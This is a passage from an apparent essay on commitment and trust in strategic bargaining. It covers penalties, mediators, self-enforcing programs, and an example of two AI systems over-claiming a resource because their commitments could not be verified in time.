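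Both countries would want to cancel the war that follows two Token PNs, and neither would complain about the breach. An agreement to burn utility has the same problem. But if the countries expect to replace the war with two announcements, worth 2 to each, they lose their reason to hold back. The penalty must therefore apply even if both want to cancel it. No court would order two countries to fight, so they would probably need a substitute, such as an equally painful payment to an outsider.

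### What the players must trust without a third party

Cryptography can replace a mediator that receives sealed labels and draws lotteries, but it can't force a country to keep its navy in port after a bad draw. Without a court or a mediator with power over the outcome, each country has to trust that its rival cares enough about its reputation or future dealings to accept such a draw. This trust is easiest to sustain if the two expect to deal with each other again. But the assumption that players avoid dominated actions is least plausible in repeated games, so a relationship that makes the promise to accept the draw credible can also weaken the case that the token game is safe.

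Programs can come closer to enforcing themselves. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé mention blockchain contracts whose transactions depend on other people's contracts, and national climate bills that take effect only if other countries' bills have certain terms. If a program completely controls the relevant action, the other players can learn what will happen by reading it. They must still trust that the code they read is the code that runs, and that its owner cannot bypass it.

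Someone must also receive both programs before either takes effect, or the players must be able to verify each other's commitments immediately. DiGiovanni describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, but can verify the other's commitment only after a delay. Both might lock in the demand during that delay and discover too late that together they have claimed 120%.
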